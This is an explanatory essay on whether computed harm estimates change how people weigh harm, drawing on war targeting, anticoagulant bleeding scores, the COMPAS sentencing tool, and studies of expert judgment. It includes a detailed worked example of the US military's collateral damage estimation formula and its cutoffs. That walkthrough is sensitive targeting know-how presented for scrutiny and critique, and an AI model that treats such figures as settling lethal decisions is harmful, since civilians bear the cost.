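# Did Numerical Estimates of Harm Change How People Weigh Harm? Evidence from War, Medicine and the Courts

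## What do these tools estimate, and what is left for people to judge?

An estimate of harm is a figure that a fixed procedure computes from recorded facts, such as how many civilians an air strike will probably kill or injure, how likely a patient is to bleed on a drug, or how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Armed forces, hospitals and courts have used such estimates since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as decision support, meaning that the tool provides information or a recommendation while a person keeps the formal power to decide. That person makes a proportionality judgment, which is a decision about whether the good an act should achieve justifies the harm it will probably do. Supporters of the tools expect the estimates to make this judgment more rigorous than intuition alone, while critics expect the estimates to replace it.

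Suppose a US commander in 2016 wants to bomb an enemy unit's headquarters on a street where families live. An analyst works through the collateral damage estimation methodology (CDM), the US military's five-level procedure for estimating harm to civilians from a planned strike, and estimates that it would cause, say, four civilian casualties.

A doctor is treating a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, raising her risk of stroke. An anticoagulant would lower that risk but make bleeding more likely. The doctor calculates her HAS-BLED score, which rates bleeding risk from zero to nine. She gets one point each for her age, an earlier bleed and the aspirin she takes, for a total of three. Ron Pisters and colleagues, who published the score in 2010, counted about 3.7 major bleeds a year per hundred patients with three points.

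The judge's case is that of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges arising from a 2013 drive-by shooting. The report the court ordered before sentencing included his results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that produces risk scores, which are numbers that represent the probability of a bad outcome. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, reports that he was rated "high risk" on every dimension and received at least six years in prison, followed by a long period of supervision. He challenged the sentence, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld it in 2016, reasoning that the score was one piece of information among many and had not determined the punishment.

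### Four steps

Commanders, doctors and judges all face decisions with the same four parts. They estimate the harm, settle how much weight to give it against the good the act should bring, sometimes apply a cutoff, and then decide what to do. A cutoff is a value of the estimate at which the recommended action changes, or at which a different person must approve it.

People easily confuse the first two. Suppose a drug prevents three strokes a year in every hundred patients and causes two major bleeds. Two patients who accept these estimates should still choose differently if they weigh the harms differently. One who considers a stroke and a bleed equally bad should take the drug. One who considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke should refuse it, because two bleeds then count for as much as four strokes.

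Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a trained analyst produced the estimate, and commanders weighed it and decided whether to strike. The President or the Secretary of Defense set the cutoffs; if they had not, the regional commander could. The main cutoff was the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed approval from a higher authority.

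| | Estimate | Weight | Cutoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike | CDM: expected civilian casualties | Commander | NCV, from the President, the defense secretary or a regional commander | Commander; a higher authority above the NCV |
| Anticoagulant | HAS-BLED: yearly chance of a major bleed | Doctor and patient | Three points, the usual mark of "high risk" | Patient, on the doctor's advice |
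| Prison sentence | COMPAS: chance of another arrest within two years | Judge, within the statute | Bands of low, medium and high risk | Judge |

On paper, the tools do the first step, supply or trigger the third, and leave the rest to people. In military doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders against treating the estimated values as "ground truth", and list objectives, the law, and risk to friendly forces among the considerations that may outweigh those values. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), described its own method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

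Estimation and judgment are less separate than they look in the table, because some weighing happens inside the estimate. In its first three levels, the CDM draws a hazard area around the target, large enough that an unprotected person standing outside it has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If the area contains no civilian buildings or other objects of concern, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. Setting the threshold at 10 percent was a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Risk labels used in court also blur the division. The US federal courts' risk tool sorts people awaiting trial into five levels. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20 percent of those at level five are charged with a new offense while on release, but a judge could easily assume that someone at that level is almost certain to offend.

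People also have to examine the estimate itself before they weigh the harm, because neither tool measures all of the expected harm. The CDM leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as a munitions store exploding. COMPAS counts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

### What "proportionate" means in each field

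Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker should expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. An estimate of civilian harm helps with these precautions because planners can change the fuze, the angle of approach or the aim point and see whether the figure falls.

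It helps much less with "excessive". In *'Excessive' ambiguity*, Wright (2012) recalls asking a panel at a 2007 training course for US Army lawyers whether there was any consensus on the word. The answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was "unreasonable". After serving as a legal adviser in Iraq and then reviewing the scholarship, he concluded that nobody can define the term. The authorities he cites disagree with each other. The ICRC's 1987 commentary holds that the treaty never justifies extensive civilian losses, whatever the military gain. Experts working with a Harvard research programme replied in 2010 that extensive harm may be lawful if the advantage is high enough, and that the test is not a comparison of the numbers of dead civilians and dead fighters. Wright observes that the US five-level method does not determine what is excessive either.

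The comparison is difficult partly because only one side has a number. According to Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual*, a commander must assess both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage. Modelling plays "an enormous role" in the assessment, but the CDM models only the harm. The commander in 2016 has no comparable procedure for estimating the military value of the headquarters.

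The doctor is better off in this respect, because stroke risk has its own score and she can estimate both benefit and harm. Both also fall on the same person, the patient, who can refuse treatment. Treatment is proportionate when the patient's expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, judged as far as possible by the patient's own values. Doctors call the risk at which the two are equal a treatment threshold.

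Sentencing has two standards that can conflict. A sentence should be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and the offender's blame, but it should also be as long as preventing further crime requires. A reoffending score is relevant only to the second standard. The conflict is clearest with young offenders. Younger people reoffend more, so a low age tends to raise the score, while many courts treat youth as a reason to blame someone less. The criminologist Norval Morris proposed a compromise that has influenced American sentencing, in which the offence sets a range and judges may consider prevention when choosing a sentence within it. Some states give the score this kind of formal role. In Virginia, for example, a low score can change a recommendation of prison to a milder one.

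Using the word "proportionality" for all these judgments hides how different they are. (Wright counts four meanings of it within international law alone.) The patient runs the risk for her own sake, while the families on the commander's street run it for somebody else's, and nobody asks them. A high casualty estimate is a reason to hold back, whereas a high reoffending score is a reason to act against the person it describes, so too much faith in the figures would tend to spare civilians but lengthen sentences. The law of war also limits how much harm is allowed, while a doctor looks for the best option available. Evidence from one field can help show how people in another respond when one of several considerations is expressed as a number, but courtroom evidence from Wisconsin can't show how many civilian deaths are excessive.

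### Why better prediction is not enough

The strongest evidence for such tools is old and concerns the first step. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained experts with simple statistical rules on the same task, such as predicting who would succeed in training, break parole or recover from a mental illness. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of this kind in 2000 and found the rules about 10 percent more accurate on average. The rules were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, the experts were in 6 to 16 percent, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest.

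Much of the advantage comes from consistency, because a formula, unlike a person, gives the same answer for the same facts. Lewis Goldberg showed this in a 1970 study of 29 clinicians who used personality-test profiles to classify psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that imitated the clinician's judgments. The formulas were, on the whole, more accurate than the clinicians.

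Results from the courts mostly fit the pattern. The Appeal cites research in which algorithms predicted missed court dates better than judges did, and very simple rules came close to the complex ones. It also cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Critics have attacked their method. Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS with a rule that used only age and previous convictions, which suggests that their result reflects a weakness in COMPAS rather than in statistical prediction.

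It is doubtful that any of this extends to war. Meehl's result depends on having many similar cases with known outcomes. The CDM uses weapons tests, combat observations and physics models, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that the method is limited by the quantity and reliability of its data. Its casualty estimate may well be more accurate than an experienced officer's guess, but the studies of parole and psychiatry are not evidence of that.

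Meehl himself described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible forecaster would abandon the equation's prediction. An override, a human decision that departs from what the tool recommends, is justified when the person knows a similarly decisive fact that the formula leaves out. But people also think they have such facts when they don't, which is one reason experts who are free to adjust a formula often do worse than the formula.

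Even if the tools' estimates are accurate, people still have to decide how much weight to give each harm. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on five years of arrest data from New York City and used it to simulate bail decisions. The model could have cut detention before trial by about 40 percent with no rise in crime, which is the result The Appeal reports, or cut crime by about a quarter with no change in detention. Both results rest on the same predictions. Choosing between them depends on how much crime a city will accept to keep one more person out of jail, which arrest records can't settle.

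### Sharpening and displacing

Researchers can look for two effects of a number on people's judgments. It sharpens them if it makes them more accurate, more consistent from person to person, or more responsive to what should matter, and it displaces them if people let the number or its cutoff settle a question they were supposed to weigh.

The first test of a tool's accuracy is calibration, which means that predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a score gives a group of patients a 10 percent risk of bleeding, about 10 percent of them should bleed. But calibration doesn't show whether the tool sharpens people's judgment. Evidence for that would be that doctors with the score see fewer strokes and bleeds among their patients than similar doctors without it, or that commanders with the estimate kill fewer civilians for comparable military results. The best evidence comes from experiments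 that randomly choose who gets the estimate.

Consistency is easy to measure. Researchers can give the same case file to fifty judges, include the score for half of them, and check whether the sentences from that half vary less than the others. But consistency alone proves little, because judges who simply obeyed the score would agree perfectly.

The best way to tell whether a commander is weighing harm or only applying a cutoff is to check whether approvals change with the target. Suppose every strike has an estimate of four civilians, but the targets range from a half-empty store of uniforms to a headquarters about to launch an attack. A commander who is weighing will approve some of these strikes and refuse others. If approvals depend only on whether the estimate is within the NCV, the commander is applying the cutoff without weighing.

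Behaviour around the cutoff is also informative, if interpreted carefully. If the NCV is ten, strikes with estimates of nine and eleven threaten almost the same harm. The cutoff is meant to change who signs the order. A sharp change in the share of strikes that go ahead looks more like displacement of judgment, although the extra paperwork alone might deter commanders. A cluster of estimates just below ten would suggest that analysts are adjusting them to stay under the cutoff.

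Low override rates are the evidence critics cite most readily, but perhaps the weakest, because people who follow a good tool will seldom override it. "Broken leg" cases, in which the file contains a fact that clearly invalidates the estimate, are more informative. People who follow the tool even in these cases show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

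Wright's account suggests what displacement might look like to those involved. In his experience of training and of Iraq, US practice relied almost exclusively on its own rules of engagement, and instructors rarely encouraged lawyers to start from the law those rules were meant to serve. People can end up asking whether an attack is within the rules instead of whether the harm is excessive, without anyone intending the change. This is one officer's recollection, and rules of engagement cover much more than casualty cutoffs. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues more broadly that over-reliance on computational models risks displacing the judgment a lawful attack requires, and could make civilian harm seem normal. The tests described above could support or weaken that argument.

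With the same tool, a commander may get a more accurate estimate of who lives on the street and also stop asking what the headquarters is worth, because the figure is under the NCV. The Harvard group's experts held that a casualty threshold for approval neither replaces the proportionality assessment nor makes an attack lawful. The commander therefore still has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, even if, as a defender of cutoffs could argue, a President or defense secretary with a better right to do so has already weighed them.

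## How well do people weigh harm without such a tool?

Whether a casualty estimate improves a commander's judgment depends partly on how good that judgment was before. Researchers can check a doctor's estimate of risk against the records of similar patients, but when a commander decides that a headquarters is worth ten civilian lives and not twenty, the law gives no figure to check that decision against.

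In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) assessed experts' judgments using three criteria that don't require a correct answer. Convergence is whether experts give similar answers about the same case. Sensitivity is whether their answers change when something relevant changes, such as the importance of the target. Robustness is whether their answers stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the question.

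### How many civilian deaths are acceptable?

The researchers presented two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. They asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each scenario.

The academics and officers did better than the laypeople on sensitivity and on understanding the principle of proportionality in the abstract. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Expertise seems to teach people which considerations matter, but not a shared way to weigh them against each other. Statman and colleagues concluded that civilians can't rely on the principle to protect them, even when an army sincerely tries to follow it, because the judgment depends so much on who makes it.

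Answers also differed by nationality. *Study Reveals*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, where Sulitzeanu-Kenan does research, reports that the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Statman told the institute that Israeli officers were "far less tolerant" of civilian casualties than their international counterparts, but the only foreign officers in the sample were American. Questionnaire answers are also poor evidence of how either army fights, which depends on its orders, targets and estimates.

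Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the difficulty as a missing coefficient. To get from the military value of a target to a permitted number of deaths, an officer has to multiply that value by something, and "nobody can actually say what this number should be." In symbols, an attack is proportionate if

H ≤ k × V

where H is the expected number of civilian deaths, V is the military value of the target, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of military value can justify. Suppose two officers both give the headquarters a value of 10. One has a k of 0.5 and would accept up to five deaths, while the other has a k of 2 and would accept up to twenty. If the estimate is four, as in the earlier example, both approve the strike and nobody notices that they disagree. If it is twelve, one approves and the other refuses.

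The CDM supplies only H. The people in the experiment named the right-hand side of the inequality, the number a commander would compare with the estimate, so a more accurate estimate could not have brought their answers closer together. If officers who use the CDM come to agree on how many deaths are acceptable, the cause must be something else, such as training, discussion or a cutoff they have all learned.

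People who accept these results have responded in different ways. Amichai Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security and democracy, wants the law to focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and its investigations afterwards, while *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) draws on virtue ethics instead.

### The same facts and different politics

An earlier experiment examined one possible source of the disagreement, people's political views. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports how 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them practising lawyers and half graduate law students, responded to a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each person read one of sixteen versions of the plan, assigned at random. The versions combined four goals, ranging from punishing a past attack to preventing a severe one by killing senior figures, with four levels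 of harm to people's rights. At the highest level of harm, the strike hit a car in a city, and the plan did not mention whether soldiers could arrest the men instead. At the lowest, the target was a motorcycle outside the city, and arrest was impossible.

Each expert then worked through a test that many constitutional courts use when a policy infringes a right. Israel's Supreme Court applied it to targeted killings in 2006. The experts had to judge whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether a less harmful plan would do as well, and whether the benefit justified the remaining harm. The law of war has traditionally required only the last of these judgments. Finally, the experts rated the plan's overall proportionality from one to six.

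The experts' judgments changed with the facts, mostly as the law would require. Experts were 20 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate if it would prevent an attack than if it would punish one. Moving the strike out of the city, so that it would endanger fewer bystanders, added another 24 points. The likely severity of the attack to be prevented made almost no difference, although it is central to how much good the strike would do. The researchers thought their wording might have been too weak.

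Politics mattered at least as much. Hawks had a 91 percent probability of judging the plan proportionate, compared with 78 percent for people in the centre and 52 percent for doves. The 39-point gap between hawks and doves is about as large as the combined effect of every change the researchers made to the harm, from a car in the city to a motorcycle outside it.

Hawks and doves started from different positions, but new facts changed their views by similar amounts, so they seemed to interpret the facts similarly. But only about twenty people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

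The structured test didn't reduce the influence of politics. Approval fell from about 76 percent on the last question alone to roughly half when a plan had to pass all four, which is unsurprising, since every extra question is another chance to say no. But the full test made the experts no more responsive to the facts, and the political gap was, if anything, slightly wider. A checklist had made them stricter without making their judgments sharper. (The researchers did not test the last question on people who had never seen the others, so the comparison is imperfect.)

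The researchers call these political preferences legally irrelevant. That description is fair if the law has an answer and politics is distorting it. But the last question is how much danger to bystanders a prevented attack can justify, and no statute or treaty gives a ratio, so the experts had to use their own. Their politics may partly reflect how they value security against the lives of strangers. Some of the gap may also be a disagreement about facts, since a dove may doubt that killings of this kind prevent attacks at all. The experiment can't separate these explanations because researchers can't randomly assign people's politics.

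### One defendant, many sentences

A criminal court has more guidance than a commander, including a statute with minimum and maximum penalties, but judges can still disagree widely about how to sentence the same person. Researchers have struggled to prove this, because no two real cases are identical and busy judges may give little thought to an invented one. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided both problems in *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025) by using a Polish examination for future judges. The 232 candidates spent six and a half hours on the same court file of more than a hundred pages, set a sentence and justified it at length. Their careers depended on the result, so they had good reason to read carefully.

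The Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that 54 percent of candidates gave one offender a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. So two random candidates would choose different kinds of punishment about six times in ten. Candidates who chose the same kind often disagreed about the amount, and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

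Uhl and Pickett call this variation noise, meaning unsystematic differences between judges, as opposed to a bias that pushes them all in one direction. Experienced judges might agree more than these candidates did, since colleagues and appeal courts would have corrected some of their outlying sentences. Uhl is less hopeful, arguing that a judge can be the harshest in the district without knowing it because judges assume everyone else sentences as they do.

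A risk score could reduce only part of this disagreement. Although all the candidates had the same file, they still had to guess whether the offender would commit another crime. A good score might make those guesses more similar, but it would not resolve the conflict between blame and prevention.

### When there is a right answer

Doctors' estimates make the clearest case for a tool, because researchers can show that the estimates are wrong. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, nearly all of them doctors and about half still in training. The survey described four ordinary patients and asked how likely each was to have a disease before a test and after a positive or negative result. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published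 research.

| Patient | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: median answer | After a positive test: evidence | After a positive test: median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 35 with a cough and fever (pneumonia) | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Woman of 45 with no symptoms (breast cancer) | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Woman of 43 with unusual chest pain (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
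| Man of 65 with foul-smelling urine but no pain (urinary infection) | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

Every median answer was too high, mainly because practitioners overestimated the chance of disease before the test. For urinary infection, a positive culture multiplies the odds by about nine, and the typical practitioner's two answers implied the same multiplier. That multiplier raises a 1 percent chance to about 8 percent, but a 20 percent chance to nearly 70 percent. A practitioner can therefore interpret the test correctly and still greatly overestimate the patient's chance of infection.

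Many practitioners also misinterpreted the test result. One question described a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Among a thousand people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about fifty who are not, so a positive result means roughly a 2 percent chance of disease, but the median answer was 95 percent.

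Overestimates also occur outside the United States. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found that their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10 percent, compared with 0.2 percent based on evidence.

Whether these errors cause bad treatment is less certain. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 71 percent of practitioners would have given the man antibiotics after a positive culture, although he had at most about an 8 percent chance of an infection. Yet one participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". If doctors treat by recognising patterns, the percentages they give researchers may have little to do with what they prescribe, and correcting those percentages may improve treatment less than one would hope. The practitioners also lacked the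 reference works and calculators they would have in a clinic.

Correct figures would probably change only some of these decisions. Nearly three quarters of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics for the woman with the cough after a negative X-ray, when her chance of pneumonia was 10 to 19 percent. Some of them presumably thought the chance was much higher, and the correct figure might change their minds. Others may have known it was low but considered missing a pneumonia far worse than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. Researchers can find out how much of a disagreement is about values by giving everyone the same trusted estimate and measuring how much disagreement remains, though some of that may concern facts the estimate doesn't cover.

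### Would people decide the same way in real life?

Most of this evidence comes from people reading descriptions of cases, with nobody's life or liberty at stake. Uhl calls such answers "cheap talk". Careless reading can look like disagreement and make people seem less consistent than they are. Surveys also leave out much of what surrounds a real decision. An officer planning a strike usually has a legal adviser, rules of engagement and a superior, any of which might make different officers more likely to reach the same answer. Fear, anger and lack of time might make their answers vary more.

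According to the targeted-killing study, real decisions would probably depend more on the facts and less on politics than its results suggest, but the political effect was too large to disappear. Some later evidence supports this view. PsyPost (2026) describes research on how many civilian casualties people consider acceptable, including a study conducted during the outbreak of the Israel-Hamas war in late 2023. The gap between left and right persisted, and the researchers attributed it mainly to differences in how much people cared about harm to individuals. The participants were living through a crisis, but they were answering questions rather than ordering strikes.

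Courts provide better evidence, because several judges often vote on the same real case. The economist Henrik Sigstad analysed more than 2,900 such cases from five settings, including the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) reports that in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, a generally more lenient judge voted for the harsher outcome while a stricter colleague voted against it. On average, the judges who voted for the harsher outcome were still stricter.

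Sigstad's figure shows that real judges with the same facts differ in more than overall severity. One may be hard on drug offences and easy on fraud, and another the reverse, so telling the strict judges to be a little more lenient would not make them all agree. The figure doesn't measure how often judges disagree, and judges who sit together, unlike a judge sitting alone, can influence each other.

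## How does the US military turn a planned strike into a casualty number?

The commander's 2016 estimate of four casualties would have come from a procedure that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in December 2015 as instruction CJCSI 3160.01B. It kept the basic outline of the 2009 edition, with five questions and five levels of analysis. Some of the rules may have changed since. Later versions are not public, and Defense Daily, a trade news service, describes the next one, 3160.01C, as classified.

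The Joint Chiefs say the CDM helps commanders obey the law of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Commanders also use it to apply limits stricter than the law, for instance when an allied government is sensitive about civilian deaths. The Joint Chiefs therefore deny that US practice under the CDM is evidence of what customary international law requires. Likewise, a cutoff of ten doesn't mean the United States considers ten casualties lawful and eleven unlawful.

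### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions that somebody must answer before an attack. In plainer words, they are:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
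4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher level of command have to decide?

Analysts spend most of their effort on the second, third and fourth questions. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a 2009 briefing by the Joint Staff's lawyers, worded the first question as "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID means positive identification. The Joint Chiefs reworded it in 2015 because identifying the target was not mainly the analyst's responsibility. The analyst now confirms that other people have identified the target.

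"Casualties" in the fourth question include the injured as well as the dead. An estimate of four could mean four deaths or four people who recover in hospital, so two strikes with the same estimate may do very different amounts of harm.

### The hazard area and the five levels

To answer the second question, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using a radius from a reference table. The radius has two parts. The first is the distance at which the risk of injury falls to an accepted threshold (at the first three levels, a 10 percent chance of a serious wound). The second is a margin for error, because the weapon may miss its aim point and the target's recorded position may be slightly wrong.

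The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors. Suppose a weapon lands within 3 metres of its aim point 90 percent of the time, and the target is within 4 metres of its recorded position 90 percent of the time (these distances are invented). The total error is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres.

If the hazard area contains nothing that needs protection, the result is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the result is "high". At the first four levels, "high" only means that the analyst has to go on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the attack usually make the hazard area smaller.

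| Level | Restriction on the attack | What "low" means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: almost any conventional weapon | Nothing to protect within the widest radius |
| 2 | Guided weapons only | Nothing to protect within the radius for guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead, sometimes with a delayed fuze | Nothing to protect within that warhead's radius |
| 4 | Usually, an explosion underground or inside the target | Less than a 1 percent chance of structural damage to nearby civilian buildings |
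| 5 | The restrictions already chosen, and sometimes a time of day | Estimated casualties at or below the NCV |

At level 4, analysts assess the risk to nearby buildings and assume that civilians are indoors. Few fragments escape when a weapon explodes underground or inside the target, so the main remaining danger is that the blast will bring down those buildings on the people inside. If analysts have reason to expect a crowd in the open, such as at a football match, they must account for it at level 5.

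Each restriction also has a drawback. A delayed fuze may spoil the intended effect on the target, and a prescribed direction of approach may take a pilot over enemy defences. The Joint Chiefs present the levels as a trade-off between harm to civilians, risk to the mission and risk to friendly forces. Planners therefore do some of the weighing at the third question, when they decide how much military risk to accept to shrink the hazard area. They usually do this before anyone has estimated casualties, and the figure the commander eventually sees depends on their decision.

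Some targets go to level 5 whatever surrounds them. These include dual-use sites, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a city, and targets where the enemy is using civilians as involuntary human shields. Analysts count these shields in the casualty estimate unless they can keep the weapon's effects away from them. They do not count voluntary shields, whom the United States treats as taking part in the fighting.

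### A worked estimate

At level 5 the analyst calculates the following for each civilian building or open space that the weapon's effects would reach:

Casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table that lists types of places, such as apartment buildings, schools and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Regional commands are responsible for the tables, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces them. The figures are based on local habits, so an analyst with better information about a particular building should use that instead.

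The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected space who are likely to become casualties. It is either 1.0 or 0.25. People outdoors get 1.0. People indoors generally get 1.0 if any part of their building is within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

Suppose a two-floor apartment building near the headquarters measures 50 by 30 feet, giving it 3,000 square feet of floor space. The analyst judges that half of that, 1,500 square feet, is affected. The public version of the density table is blank, so this example uses invented densities of 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 during the day. Only the outer half of the hazard radius touches the building, so the factor is 0.25.

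Night: 1.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 3

Day: 1.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, rounded up to 1

If other buildings were affected, the analyst would add their figures before rounding. Finally, the analyst compares the totals with the NCV. If the NCV is 1, the night estimate exceeds it and the day estimate doesn't, so the result is "low" with the restriction "Day attack only". If the NCV is 0, both estimates exceed it, so the result is "high" and the strike needs approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, unless they have delegated that authority.

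If the inner half of the radius reaches one corner of the building, the factor becomes 1.0, and the estimates rise to 12 at night and 3 by day.

| NCV | Factor 0.25 (night 3, day 1) | Factor 1.0 (night 12, day 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Higher authority decides | Higher authority decides |
| 1 | Day attack only | Higher authority decides |
| 3 | Low, day or night | Day attack only |
| 12 | Low, day or night | Low, day or night |

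The procedure helps most when it leads planners to attack while most residents are out. In the first example, attacking by day cuts the estimate from three casualties to one. But the analyst adds the daytime restriction only if the night estimate is above the NCV. With an NCV of 3, the strike is "low" at any hour, even though attacking by day would be expected to spare two people. A commander who looks at both estimates can still choose to attack by day, and the duty to take feasible precautions may require it.

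A "low" rating also means different things at different levels. At level 1 it means there is nobody to protect within the widest hazard area, while at level 5, with an NCV of 12, it can mean twelve people dead or injured. A chart in the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing shows no expected casualties at levels 1 to 4 and casualties at level 5. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs warned commanders that they assume significant risk when they attack any level 5 target, including one rated "low".

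### How firm is the number?

Small judgments can move the result across a cutoff. Analysts estimate the affected share of a building to the nearest 5 percent. A colleague who judged the apartment building 55 percent affected would get a night estimate of 3.3, which rounds up to 4. With an NCV of 3, the first analyst's estimate would allow an attack at any hour, but the colleague's would allow one only by day. The casualty factor matters much more. It quadruples the estimate when the hazard radius moves by a foot, though the real danger to the residents presumably rises gradually.

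Analysts can base the hazard area on the nearest civilian building or the weakest one, or they can assess each building separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this choice can raise or lower the casualty estimate, and they ask analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. Commanders must also be told about the uncertainties in the techniques used to reduce harm. But the estimate consists of one figure for the day and one for the night, with no range around either, and only those figures are compared with the NCV.

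Some of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. The reference tables round radii up and, for guided weapons, assume the least accurate guidance system. But the calculation omits passers-by, malfunctioning weapons, unknown delivery errors, changes of tactics by pilots or gunners, and secondary explosions, such as the one that US investigators blamed for most of the civilian deaths in a strike on Mosul in March 2017. The tables also assume soft soil and rolling terrain, although the hazard can extend significantly further on flat, open land.

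The cautious assumptions tend to raise the estimate and most of the omissions lower it, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the total is usually too high or too low. Finding out would require comparing many estimates with the casualties that followed. According to Defense Daily, the Defense Department considers its process rigorous and routinely updates it with analyses of weapons and strikes. Defense Daily also quotes an argument that recalibrating the model would either free commanders from a false concern, if it overestimates casualties, or correct an underestimate. Neither statement shows whether the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that strikes with an estimate of three, for example, cause about three casualties on average.

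Better calibration of the formula would not fix the largest acknowledged problem, which is misidentified targets. In a footnote to the five questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that these cause most incidents of collateral damage, but they give no figures. The analyst relies on other people's identification of the target. If they mistake a family's home for a purely military headquarters, the formula counts the neighbours and leaves out the family. The estimate could be zero, and every step could be correct, yet the strike could kill everyone in the house. A zero estimate therefore does not show that a strike is safe, because it covers the risk to people near the target but not the risk that the target is the wrong one.

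Many attacks don't get a full estimate. The Joint Chiefs don't require one for tank guns, machine guns or most of the guns that aircraft carry, because the danger from these comes mainly from where the rounds scatter. When a target may soon disappear, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. The CDM also doesn't limit a unit's right to defend itself.

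### Where does the weighing happen?

The Joint Chiefs tell commanders, alongside their "ground truth" warning, to use "sound judgment to weigh risks versus gains", but the instructions for level 5 are narrower. The fifth question asks whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher command must decide. When the Joint Chiefs explain which questions the casualty estimate answers, they repeat only the part about higher command. They call the NCV "the primary decision aid". An analyst can follow every step for the apartment building, from measuring the floors to writing "Day attack only", without knowing the headquarters' military value. The worksheet has columns for length, width, density and casualties, but none for military advantage.

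This is reasonable if the analyst's job is only to estimate harm. But the training requirements blur the line between estimating harm and judging proportionality. Analysts must learn to explain how a level 5 "low" and a level 5 "high" address "the legal imperative of proportionality". An officer who has learned to connect "low" with proportionality could easily conclude, wrongly, that a strike below the NCV has passed the legal test. For cyber operations and similar capabilities, the Joint Chiefs state that estimating collateral effects is "separate and distinct from proportionality analysis". An equally plain statement in the level 5 instructions would make that mistake less likely.

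A defender of the system can reply that the weighing belongs to other stages of planning. In the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, estimating collateral damage is one part of a six-phase cycle. Before that stage, planners ask which of the commander's objectives a target serves, and intelligence agencies comment on its significance. The commander's decision is a separate, later phase, and the lawyers state that commanders "must conduct a proper proportionality analysis". The briefing also shows that in Afghanistan the authority to approve a strike depended on the type of target as well as the estimate. Such a rule takes some account of military value, because its writers can let a local commander accept more risk for some kinds of target than for others.

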